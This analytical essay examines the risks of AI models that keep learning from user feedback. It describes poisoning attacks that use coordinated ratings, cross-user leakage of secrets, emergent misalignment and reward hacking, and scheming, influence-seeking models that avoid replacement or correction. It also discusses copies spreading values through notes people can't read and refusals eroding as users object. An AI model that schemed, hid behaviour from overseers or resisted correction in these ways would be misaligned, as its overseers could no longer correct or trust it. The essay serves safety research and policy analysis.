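These experiments used small open models, not live products, and companies may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. Hundreds of ratings from one account, all promoting the same odd claim, would also be fairly easy to spot if anyone looked. The study is evidence that ratings alone can change what a model presents as true or acceptable, not just its tone, but nobody has shown that a few hundred ratings would do the same to a large commercial chatbot.

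### Why more honest feedback may not help

In the headline experiment, adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples and much less on their share. They attribute this to the hostile examples all shifting the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't counteract them.

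A simplified calculation shows when this should hold. Suppose that training goes through the data once in batches of B examples, with step size η. There are n hostile examples, each of which pushes the weights towards the false claim by an amount g, and the other examples have no effect in that direction. The total push is

ηng / B.

The total number of examples, N, doesn't appear. Adding unrelated feedback makes training longer but leaves the push as it was. If the developer instead makes the batches larger so that the number of steps, T, stays fixed, then B = N/T and the push becomes

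ηTg × n/N,

which does shrink as honest feedback grows. The result with 10,000 examples may therefore not carry over to a company like Cursor, which trains in large batches. (The calculation also ignores the fact that each example has less effect as the model learns the claim.)

Honest feedback helps more directly when it concerns the same claim. Suppose that attackers give a false answer a approvals, that honest users give it b disapprovals, and that all these ratings have equal strength. If a filter lets through a fraction p of the hostile ratings and a fraction q of the honest ones, training favours the false answer when

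pa > qb.

With 100 hostile ratings, 30 honest ones and no filter, the attackers win. A filter that removes 80% of the hostile ratings and 10% of the honest ones leaves 20 hostile ratings against 27 honest ones, so the attackers lose. On a topic with 10,000 honest ratings, they would lose even without a filter. A small group therefore has the most influence over obscure subjects, where few other people ask questions or know the right answer.

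Coordination increases a without making any one person look unusual. If a developer counts at most five ratings per account, an attacker with one account can contribute only five, while 20 people with one account each can contribute 100. Tay's attackers could recruit helpers from 4chan within minutes. Hammond's list of fixes for Tay included preventing it from learning from a single user, which would have done little against a group.

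### One customer's secrets in another's session

Shared weights can also reveal information that a user meant to keep private. Suppose Ana pastes in the fares for a ferry route that her company hasn't announced. If the developer trains the model to predict the text of her conversation, the update makes those fares slightly more likely to appear after similar text. Someone at a rival company could later ask about the route and get the right fares, even though neither person did anything improper.

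The risk depends on how the developer uses the conversation. A thumbs-up by itself reveals almost nothing about the fares, but if it approves a reply that repeats them, training makes that reply more likely. Repetition increases the risk, since the weights may retain very little from one session among millions but much more if forty of Ana's colleagues paste in the same price list. Hillel and colleagues summarise research from other settings showing that outsiders can recover some training data from a finished model. Leakage between customers through frequent updates is still mainly a prediction, because few products update that way and most providers exclude business customers' data by default.

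Leakage and steering both become possible when a training method learns a lot from one person's conversations. If removing all of Ana's sessions from the training data would leave the new weights almost unchanged, then Ben can learn almost nothing about her from the model, and she can't have steered it. Self-distillation adapted a model to one simulated user quickly, which would be very useful in a private assistant but alarming in one that Ana shares with her competitors.

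Frequent learning would also undermine a common security precaution. An assistant is most dangerous when a single session combines confidential information, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out. The untrusted text may contain instructions to leak the information, so developers try to keep at least one of the three out of any session. If the model learns from everyone's sessions, the three no longer have to be present in the same one. Ana could supply the secret, an attacker could use feedback to make the model more talkative about ferry companies, and a third person's ordinary session could provide the way to send the secret out.

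### Whether a loop that outsiders can redirect has a goal

On a generous reading, Tay could count as a failed cross-user optimizer. One system served many people, its replies affected what they typed next, and Microsoft expected it to improve by talking to them. If Tay also learned to imitate its users, similarity to their speech was a kind of common score. Coordinated abuse would have changed which behaviour scored well, and Tay would have shifted towards that behaviour. The failure would then lie in the choice of score, because the loop would have worked as designed.

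The case against is stronger. Tay clearly met only one of the four conditions for a single optimizer, which is that outputs influence later data. Nobody has documented shared learning or a score, and a function that repeats any sentence on request doesn't favour one sentence over another. Tay's other tweets showed no consistent direction either. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism. We would expect such contradictions from a bot that reuses scraps of other people's text, whereas selection for one measure should have made one attitude more common over time.

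The people attacking Tay fit the description of an optimizer much better than Tay did. They wanted a particular result, tried many approaches, found one that worked and spread it. Neff and Nagy argue in a journal article that understanding Tay's collapse requires seeing agency as something the people and the bot exercised together. That seems a fair description of how the tweets came about, but the goal came from the people. Nothing known about Tay would have made it continue in the same direction once they stopped.

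A loop that trains on ratings is different because it has a score. Attackers who submit false approvals change the data the scoring rule uses without changing the rule. Training still raises recorded approval, but recorded approval now favours insecure code. The loop can therefore reliably optimize its score without having a stable goal in the world, because anyone with enough influence over the ratings can change what the score rewards.

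This makes an open loop poor at pursuing any one outcome for long, since another group can redirect it later. Protecting it from outsiders would make its direction steadier, whether that direction is good or bad. For example, if the sudden burst of complaints about GPT-4o's flattery had arrived as thumbs-down ratings, it could have looked like an attack, and a filter designed to catch coordination might have discarded it.

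## Whether the trained model would acquire goals of its own

An update loop that outsiders can redirect has no fixed goal in the world, but the model it trains could still acquire one and keep it after the updates stop. The cases of GPT-4o and Composer don't support a claim this strong, so it needs a separate argument.

### Rewarded for an outcome or aiming at it

Suppose users like Ben return more often when an assistant praises their progress, and training has therefore made praise more common. Training has then selected for return visits, but the model may have acquired only a habit of praising people, without aiming at return visits or anything else.

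The difference matters because very different motives can produce the same behaviour in training, and so earn the same score, yet lead to different behaviour afterwards. Alex Mallen, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains this in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The table applies his categories to Ben's assistant.

| What drives the praise | Why training keeps it | What might happen once ratings no longer count |
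|---|---|---|
| A kludge, or patchwork of habits | Praise has earned approval in similar contexts | The model still praises people in familiar situations but has no plan for new ones |
| Reward-seeking | The model aims for a high score in the current session | It acts as though ratings still counted, or falls back on other motives |
| Influence-seeking | The model aims to remain the one in use | It avoids anything that might get it replaced |
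| Scheming | The model needs to stay in use to pursue some other long-term goal | It pursues that goal when it has the chance |

Mallen calls reward-seeking and influence-seeking two kinds of fitness-seeking, because both aim at being selected by training or at something close to it. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, he argues that such goals are plausible because they are simple. A single aim applies in every context, so training may reinforce it more often than a narrow habit. Scheming requires the further reasoning that approval is worth seeking only while it serves the long-term goal. If the model never uses that condition during training, the condition may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

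Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Habits alone are enough to explain the known effects of user feedback, such as Composer's needless questions and the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned.

### Five steps from feedback to a lasting goal

The argument that learning from users would give a model lasting goals runs as follows. Feedback from deployment becomes a large share of training, and it rewards behaviour with lasting effects on people. Because the model can represent those effects, it can come to aim at them. This goal then generalises, so the model pursues it in every session, and later updates preserve it.

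Deployment feedback is still a limited part of the training that companies have described. Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated tasks, and Han and colleagues gave Love reactions a weight of at most 0.3. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI agents that are good at continual learning could do most of their learning during deployment. Even a small share of deployment feedback may still pose a risk, because a few per cent of bad examples can change how a model behaves in contexts that resemble them.

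A more serious objection is that most updates do not credit a response for effects beyond its own session. Long jobs would weaken this objection. If Ana's assistant spends three weeks rebuilding the booking system and its reward depends on the result, training credits it for three weeks of consequences without anyone linking separate sessions. But slow rewards allow fewer rounds of selection. A developer who waits six months to judge each generation of a model gets two rounds a year, compared with about 1,750 on a five-hour cycle.

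The claim that the model can represent lasting effects is easier to accept. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about customer loyalty, and Jiang and colleagues found that many can already adapt a sales pitch to a customer's weakness. However, a model that can predict Ben's return may still praise him for some other reason. If habitual warmth earns just as much approval, predicting his return does not raise the model's score, so training does not push the model to base its praise on that prediction. Prediction becomes useful when the best response differs from person to person in ways that no simple habit can capture. This step therefore depends on how much better a model scores by predicting people than by treating them all alike.

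Even if the model acquires a goal, its copies may not share it. The same weights run in every session, but if Ana's assistant aims for a high score in her session and Ben's aims for a high score in his, neither has a reason to help the other. Mallen expects a reward-seeking copy would readily report another copy's misbehaviour if that earned a reward. By contrast, a goal such as keeping people dependent on the assistant would be the same in every session, so the copies could work towards it together.

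Training may not settle how far a goal extends. In basic reinforcement learning, an update reinforces the action at time t according to its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where each r is a reward and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later ones. If the only reward is R at the end of the session and γ is 1, every action has the same return, R. A model that cares about the whole session's reward then behaves exactly like one in which each action serves only its own return. Ordinary ratings similarly can't distinguish a wish to please Ben today from a wish to please people in general, as long as both produce the same replies.

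Finally, the goal has to survive later training. Updates will tend to remove a goal that lowers approval, and a goal that doesn't affect approval may fade. If the company moves to a new model trained from scratch, it discards the old weights. A model that understood its situation might behave well to avoid being changed, which would leave the update with nothing to correct. This can explain how a goal lasts but not how it arises, because it assumes the model already has a goal to protect.

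If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would have about a 33% chance of being true. At 50% each, the chance would be about 3%. These numbers are only illustrations, but someone who is confident in the conclusion from this argument needs to be very confident in every step. A model could also acquire goals in a way that doesn't depend on all five.

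### Bad lessons that spread beyond their subject

The LessWrong sequence describes three ways continual learning could change a model's goals. Developers may lose control over how the model generalises from what it learns, the model may revise its values by reflecting on them, and values may spread from one running copy to another. The first has the best experimental evidence.

Before release, a company can choose a model's training tasks, remove those that encourage bad behaviour and add examples of good conduct, but a model that keeps learning after release learns from whatever work customers bring. The LessWrong post compares this with people whose jobs change them, such as professionals who become less honest about their time because they earn more by billing more hours.

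In earlier work, training a model to write insecure code also led it to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad behavior can cause bad behavior in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work.

The result most relevant to Composer's reward hacks is from November 2025, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked exploitable rewards in the company's own reinforcement learning to broader misalignment. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that hacks were allowed substantially reduced this misalignment. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to let the model learn the hack without learning that it is the sort of assistant that cheats. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found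 that misalignment still appeared in some contexts after later training on human feedback.

Dubiński and colleagues studied this remaining misalignment by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, at most 2.1% of answers were misaligned. The rates were much higher when the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure examples. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, and some misalignment remained even with 5%.

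Later training mostly hid the problem. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its ordinary answers looked fine, but when the coding prompt was used, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. Even a rate this low is a concern for a coding assistant with millions of sessions.

Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used the same prompt again, 11.6% of the model's answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Cursor trains its model on the model's own responses, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. But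 training on its own responses didn't help Qwen3-32B, one of the other models tested.

These experiments show that feedback could change a model's character well beyond the behaviour people rated, but not that the model would acquire a goal. A model that gives an ugly answer to one question in five may have no plan connecting those answers. Also, the models in the mixing experiments learned by imitating bad examples, whereas users mostly approve or reject what a model has already written.

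### How far repeated updates can move a model

Training a model on harmless tasks seems to change its behaviour less when the training uses rewards than when it uses examples to imitate. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of their behaviour, including sycophancy, acceptance of correction and stated interest in power. Imitation changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 points for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Only three of the 60 reinforcement learning results counted as clear shifts.

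Imitation led to improvements as often as deteriorations, so the shifts look more like side effects than a steady move towards bad goals. User feedback could be worse than either method, because it is easier to exploit than a maths test with a known answer. Elcock and colleagues also followed single training runs, not months of updates in which the model's behaviour affected its later data.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities reduced the drift from imitation. In two models, a strong penalty cut the average change across a more detailed set of measures from 4.68 points to 2.29, though it also undid some improvements.

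In a continual loop, the effect of a penalty on changes to the model depends on which checkpoint the changes are measured from. Suppose that each update can move some trait by 0.01 percentage points. Over a year of updates every five hours, random movements would typically add up to about 0.4 points, but movements in a consistent direction would add up to 17.5. A penalty measured from the previous checkpoint would allow this larger change because each step is tiny, whereas one measured from a fixed, well-tested checkpoint would resist it.

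The LessWrong sequence calls updates bounded if they can't take a model arbitrarily far from the version developers tested before deployment. It also distinguishes updates that people can read, such as a file of notes, from opaque ones, usually changes to weights. Both distinctions are matters of degree. The sequence considers goal change much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and opaque.

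Composer's updates are opaque, and Cursor has not said whether anything limits their total size. Cursor's tests before each release provide some protection, but a test that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it could miss slow drift.

Readable updates can also make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that accumulated strategies in memory while its weights stayed fixed. Its refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that safety declined with a fixed model. Its agents gained experience on web tasks or harmless household tasks and retrieved the three most relevant items at each step. In an example from *SEABench* (2026), an agent that had updated itself disclosed access information that an otherwise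 matching agent kept private.

In all of these cases, behaviour became less safe without any evidence of a new aim. An agent whose notes are full of completed tasks may simply be more inclined to complete the next one, even if it is harmful. But staff could at least read those notes and test the agent without them.

### Values that a model simplifies for itself

A model might also change its goals by thinking about them. The LessWrong sequence uses Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main human example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, replacing many rules with the single aim of maximizing welfare.

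An assistant might start out trying to be honest with Ben, encourage him and help him finish his website. These aims conflict when his code is bad. The assistant might resolve the conflict by concluding that all three aims were ways of satisfying Ben, but that simpler value would also permit lying to him. It could instead conclude that all three were ways of helping him learn. Simplifying values can improve them or make them worse, and it is hard to predict which.

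The sequence gives several reasons to expect models to reflect on their values. Their goals will sometimes conflict, and they will meet situations for which nobody has clear preferences. A discovery in philosophy might also change how a model understands something it values, such as consciousness. Some developers also encourage reflection. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them as its own.

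Several researchers disagree that the trained model would acquire goals of its own, as the sequence acknowledges. An assistant can think hard about how to build a website without asking whether websites are worth building. The sequence argues in response that choosing how to reach a goal involves judging whether subgoals are worthwhile, so a capable agent will need the ability to question goals. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the agent will question its most basic values, as the sequence also acknowledges.

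Continual learning makes any such reflection matter more, because a conclusion can outlast the session that produced it. If the model can write the conclusion into notes that are loaded into every session, one unusual conversation could affect millions of others. Training on ratings preserves much less. It can reinforce the replies that followed from a conclusion only if people liked them, and even then it may strengthen a habit of giving similar replies without preserving the reasoning behind them.

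Mallen's account of selection doesn't cover this kind of change. He admits that his model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI system's motives. He also argues that fitness-seeking would probably not survive reflection well, since a concept like reward has no obvious meaning in many situations a powerful model could face. A minor long-term goal might then become the dominant one.

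### Whether influence-seeking values would spread

Values could also pass between copies of a model without any change in what people reward. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Mallen argues that values that favour long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on. He imagines a model that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and leaves notes about its objections in a memory bank that people can't read. Later copies read the notes, and some come to agree and add their own, so the rare attitude becomes common.

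This is an evolutionary argument, so it needs variation between copies, a way for later copies to inherit a value, and selection that favours some values over others. For a shared memory, a simple calculation combines them. Let w be the chance that a session with a certain value writes a note promoting it, m the number of later sessions that read the note, and a the chance that each reader adopts the value. Each session with the value then produces on average

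R = w × m × a

new ones, and the value spreads from a small start only if R is above 1.

Suppose 1,000 sessions read each note and 5% of them adopt its value. A value that gives a session no reason to promote it might have a w of 0.001, so R is 0.05 and the value dies out. A value that favours influence might have a w of 0.5, which makes R 25. Mallen's argument is essentially that such values have a much higher w. But if training makes the model so resistant that only one session in 1,000 adopts the value, R falls to 0.5, and even a value that favours influence dies out.

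One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that if intensive training has not produced a power-seeking model, the weaker selection among text notes is unlikely to do so. The commenter also expects notes that spread quickly to outcompete notes that serve a long-term plan, so sloppy work and reward hacks would spread before any desire for power.

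According to a reply defending the post, an ambitious goal could first arise from an ambitious assignment or from reflection, and might then persist because the model tries to preserve it. On this account, the future is also more relevant in deployment than in training, because a copy's work remains in place and later copies can continue it. The commenter accepts that long-term thinking may come more naturally in deployment, but still expects it to be very hard to find a piece of text that turns a well-trained model into a schemer.

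The commenter has the stronger argument about today's readable notes, because nobody has shown that a reader has more than a tiny chance of adopting such a value.

 

Training on ratings is an even less direct route. It provides inheritance, since each checkpoint usually starts from the weights of the last, and variation in responses, but it selects for approval. Mallen notes that people decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour, so a copy has no built-in way to send a message to its successors. To send one, it would have to be gaming its training already, perhaps in coordination with other copies, and one session among a million would still have almost no effect on the update.

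If a developer trained the model to predict the text of its own past conversations so that it remembered them, whatever one copy wrote could influence later copies more directly, even if no user had approved of it.

There are a few possible examples of spread, none involving ratings. Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from Redwood Research, cites a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. The LessWrong sequence cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuade users to share prompts that bring out the same character elsewhere. Both cases suggest that a trait can spread between sessions through public text and human helpers, but they don't establish that a model had a lasting goal. Mallen's original post calls the risk "currently speculative".

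### Why a model's character may hold

Developers already train models to have a particular character, and that training may be hard to override. The LessWrong sequence expresses cautious optimism that this training will improve. It suggests that a company with a cycle like Cursor's could add a little character training to each batch of lessons from users before release. Mallen recommends giving models several layers of protection, including firm rules and virtues that discourage seeking power. In the calculation above, a stable character lowers *a*, the chance that a copy adopts a value it reads about.

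According to the sequence, companies are also somewhat unlikely to give the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if readable notes are good enough for most jobs. They could instead release tested snapshots that no longer change, though their own staff would still work with the agents that keep learning. Competition could undermine this restraint if openly available agents with unlimited learning were much more capable.

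A snapshot that passes its tests can still be unsafe in situations the tests don't cover. For example, the model that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on helpful conversations would have passed a standard test but failed one with a coding prompt. Testing is even harder for an agent with months of accumulated memories, because a developer can't easily reproduce the chain of events that led to them.

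Fast learning can also repair a model. If an assistant starts to mislead people in a situation nobody anticipated, its developer could make a lasting correction within hours, which may work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. According to the sequence, however, methods that teach skills efficiently may not teach good values equally well.

Repeatedly correcting a model could even make a bad goal harder to find. Mallen expects reward-seeking to be fairly noticeable at first, because a model that cares only about the current session has little reason to hide its behaviour for long. If a developer keeps training against each visible sign, the motives that remain may be those that avoid detection, such as influence-seeking. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some reliable measures of behaviour out of training and using them only to check the result, provided they are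 willing to delay a release when those measures look bad.

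## Ways to loosen the coupling and what each leaves in place

Behavioural measures that aren't used in training can warn a developer that the loop has gone wrong, but they don't weaken it. The developer can weaken the loop only by cutting or narrowing one of the links through which Ana's reactions change Ben's assistant.

| Measure | What it weakens | What still connects users |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each user, or learning on the user's own device | Shared weights | The common base model and any later training of it on users' data |
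| Readable notes instead of weight changes | Changes that nobody can inspect | Any notes that several users share |
| Delayed and filtered batches | The loop's speed, and the feedback that the filter catches | All feedback that passes the filter |
| A limit on drift from a tested version | The total effect of many updates | Every change within the limit |
| Scores from informed reviewers | The influence of users' approval | Shared weights, which now follow the reviewers' opinions |
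| Release decisions that ignore retention | Selection for return visits | Users' reactions in the training data |

### Learning separately for each user

Giving each user a separate adapter on a frozen main model keeps Ana's corrections from changing Ben's assistant. It also stops her unannounced fares from leaking to a rival through the weights, and anyone who tries to corrupt the assistant affects only their own copy.

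A single-user adapter learns more slowly. Someone who opens five sessions a day would need about 1,100 years to produce the two million sessions used earlier to detect a slight rise in thumbs-ups. It also won't learn from a rare bug that only other users have encountered.

An isolated assistant can still deteriorate. In one of Kongsilp's experiments with small models in a simulated shop, five models judged their own purchases after hearing the user's reaction, then trained every night on the attempts they considered good. Their average score peaked at 52 out of 100 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from the true outcomes finished at 61. With isolation, a fault like this affects one person instead of millions, but a company that collects no data from the device may never find out about it.

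### Notes that people can read

Storing lessons as readable notes lets staff find and delete bad ones, and keeping each user's notes private also stops one user's lessons from affecting another. But staff can't read every note once there are millions, and notes take up room in the context. Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as sensing when a programmer wants a suggestion.

Deleting a note doesn't always remove its influence. For example, an assistant might follow a shared note to reassure people before mentioning problems, and users might rate the results highly for three months before staff delete the note. If the next model trains on those ratings, it may learn to do the same without the note. To prevent this, the developer would have to record which notes were present in each conversation and leave the conversations that the deleted note influenced out of training.

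### Slower and cleaner batches

Holding feedback for several weeks gives staff time to examine it, but delays useful fixes and makes the training data staler. The wait also doesn't change what users reward. In the toy model where feedback adds s to a habit's log-odds at each update, the log-odds settle at h₀ + s/k whether updates come every five hours or every ten weeks.

Filtering reduces s. If a filter removes 80% of the feedback that reinforces a habit, s falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and the habit spreads from 5% of responses to only about 7%, instead of 28%. But a filter that removes only the feedback behind blatant flattery leaves s unchanged for subtle flattery, which still reaches 28%.

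A stricter filter also discards good training examples. Kongsilp tested two versions of a judge on the same 2,622 recorded reactions. The earlier version misclassified 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, and the later one only 1.0%. But the later version also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. One of the five models trained with the later version still collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

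Capping each account's contribution limits a lone attacker and makes leaks less likely, but it has no effect on a preference that most users share.

### Asking someone other than the user

Reviewers with relevant knowledge can score replies in place of users. If they can check the airline's database, they can mark down a false claim that a booking succeeded. They also have less reason to reward flattery, because they aren't the ones being flattered. But reading a million sessions at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work for one person, and users would have to let strangers read their conversations. In practice, reviewers would score a sample, and a reward model trained on those scores would score the rest.

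Reviewers who see only conversations that users complained about will miss any harm that users enjoy. If 2% of users are easy to manipulate and the assistant gives them harmful advice in 75% of their sessions, then 1.5% of all sessions are harmful. A random sample of 200 sessions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these. But a reviewer who sees it may take it for an isolated mistake, since they can't tell from one conversation that the model treats other people differently.

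Informed reviewers can improve the pooled score, but Ana and Ben still both receive a model that follows one set of opinions. The reviewers may also share blind spots.

### Why freezing the model is not enough

With periodic releases, Ana can't affect the frozen version that Ben is using now, but she can still affect the next one. If D(θ) again stands for the data that people produce while using a model with weights θ, the cycle is

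θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, D(θₜ)),

where F covers everything the developer does between releases.

The coupling can survive even if the developer removes all user data from training. Suppose the developer still chooses among n candidates by a user metric, such as return visits. The candidates differ in how much they flatter people, with a standard deviation of σ, and flattery has a correlation of ρ with the metric. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing the candidate with the best result raises flattery by an average of

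ρσmₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates, mₙ is about 1.54, so with ρ = 0.5 each release adds 0.77σ. If each new set of candidates starts from the previous winner and varies as much as the last set did, five releases add almost 4σ.

Ignoring retention would remove the direct selection for return visits. In the earlier comparison, the developer would choose behaviour A, which earned more approval per session, over B, which brought more people back. The company would give up a commercially important measure, and approval can still act as a partial proxy for retention. A candidate that has changed its own users may also get higher approval from them, which is the problem context swapping is meant to solve. OpenAI has promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release despite good A/B results, which limits this selection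 but doesn't end it.

A company could go further and use neither user data nor user metrics. Ana could then influence Ben's assistant only indirectly, for instance by complaining to staff or posting online a conversation that later enters a training set. But the company would lose much of its evidence about how well the product works for real people.

### How test results expire

Freezing a model has a clear safety benefit because people use the same model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates what happens without freezing through an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, it begins to learn from its users, so its behavior may no longer match those findings.

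Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request. One says he is a security professional who needs the code for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Many of these users are telling the truth, and others are developers trying to finish their work. If updates favour whatever satisfies users, they train CodeBot to give in after an objection. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

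Users' approval is an especially poor guide here, because a criminal is also satisfied with malware that works. Say that 98% of those who object are honest and that helping one of them is worth 1, while helping a dishonest person does harm H to somebody else. The average value of giving in is

0.98 − 0.02H,

which is negative when H is above 49. The ratings stay high whatever H is, because the victims don't rate the conversation.

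Comparing each checkpoint with the last may not reveal the problem. Suppose CodeBot at first refuses 95% of the time after an objection, and each update lowers the log-odds of refusing by 0.05. The first update reduces the rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, which a test with 1,000 prompts per checkpoint couldn't distinguish from chance. After 60 updates, CodeBot refuses about half the time. On Composer's five-hour schedule, that would take twelve and a half days, and every checkpoint could pass regression tests like Cursor's.

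The article describes other ways results could become outdated. CodeBot might learn about exploits from legitimate discussions among security researchers, or become more cautious only when a conversation resembles a test. New lessons might also overwrite its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. These are thought experiments, and the article reports no measurements of how quickly these changes would happen.

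A developer can test the model repeatedly as it learns, but the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The developer can keep its own test conversations out of training, but outside evaluators who use the public product would have to tell the developer which conversations were tests, or risk having the model train on them.

### Four proposals for models that keep changing

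The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on drift, update logs, a separation between stable and changing parts, and continuous certification, but acknowledges that none is fully developed.

A drift limit needs a measure of distance from the tested model. One candidate is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = E[Σ_y π(y | x, θ) log(π(y | x, θ) / π(y | x, θ₀))],

where θ₀ stands for the tested weights and E is an average over contexts. D is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart.

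Because D is an average, a limit on it can miss the changes that matter most. If users object to a refusal in 1% of CodeBot's sessions, and its refusal rate in those sessions falls from 95% to 50%, D rises by about 0.008. If CodeBot starts 60% of its answers with "Sure" instead of 50%, D rises by about 0.020. A limit of 0.01 would therefore allow the drop in refusals but block the more frequent use of "Sure". Separate limits for sensitive kinds of request would work better, but someone would have to identify those kinds in advance. Any limit also blocks useful learning once the model reaches it.

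Update logs could help investigators determine whether harm came from the original training or from later learning. However, a log of a million conversations doesn't show what the model learned from them, and keeping it for years conflicts with deleting users' data. Saved checkpoints may be more practical. If the model is updated every five hours, staff would need at most 11 tests to find which of a year's updates introduced a lasting fault, by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint in the remaining range. This search wouldn't work for CodeBot's refusals, because they decline gradually over many updates.

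Keeping some of a model's weights fixed doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because a response depends on all the weights together. In Kongsilp's experiments, the base model never changed, and all learning took place in an adapter attached to its top eight layers. The models bought something in 19% of test tasks before training, but those that collapsed did so in only 4%. Starting a new adapter every two days and freezing the older ones didn't prevent a decline either. These experiments measured shopping, not safety. Separating the fixed weights from the changing ones does make recovery easier, because removing the adapter immediately restores the original model.

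Continuous certification would let regulators monitor the model's behaviour as it changes instead of approving it once. If a full set of tests took two days, the results would be about ten checkpoints out of date on Composer's schedule. The article suggests that researchers might eventually be able to check a model's internal mechanisms after every batch of updates instead, such as 50 features that together produce refusals, but the necessary tools don't exist yet. This check might also miss the problem in the article's example, because CodeBot could keep its refusal mechanism intact but use it less after learning to believe people who object.

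The article's more modest idea of a validity period seems easier to adopt. Each test report would specify how long its results hold and what would trigger a new evaluation.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has rules for learning systems, but they apply only to AI it classes as high-risk, which includes many uses in hiring, education and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. They must also protect the system against data poisoning where appropriate.

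A hiring tool that learns from the careers of the people it recommended is a clear example, because it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done. It is less clear whether flattery would count as a biased output.

High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. They need another after a substantial modification, meaning a change that wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes from continued learning don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered them.

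A company might declare, for example, that its hiring tool will learn from recruiters' corrections while its accuracy stays between 88% and 94%. Updates that keep accuracy within that range could then avoid a new assessment, but a fall to 80% could require one.

This works much like a drift limit, except that the provider has a lot of control over its width. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. For hiring and most other listed uses, Article 43 also has providers do the assessment themselves, without an outside body. CERRE recommends clearer official criteria and lists further training on human feedback among the changes they could classify.

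The main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that this law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law also amended Article 43, but the Commission warns that its page doesn't yet show the new wording.

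Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital explaining this exception doesn't say whether months of learning from users would count as a design change. If it doesn't, a company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and let it keep learning without meeting the new requirements.

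### Planned changes to medical devices

American law has a similar exemption for medical devices. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. FDA guidance asks manufacturers to describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

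Specifying updates in advance suits software that reads medical scans, because its maker can plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals and set the tests it must pass. It would be much harder to describe in advance what a chatbot will learn from millions of users.

*Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says it is unclear how the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules apply together when a device keeps learning.

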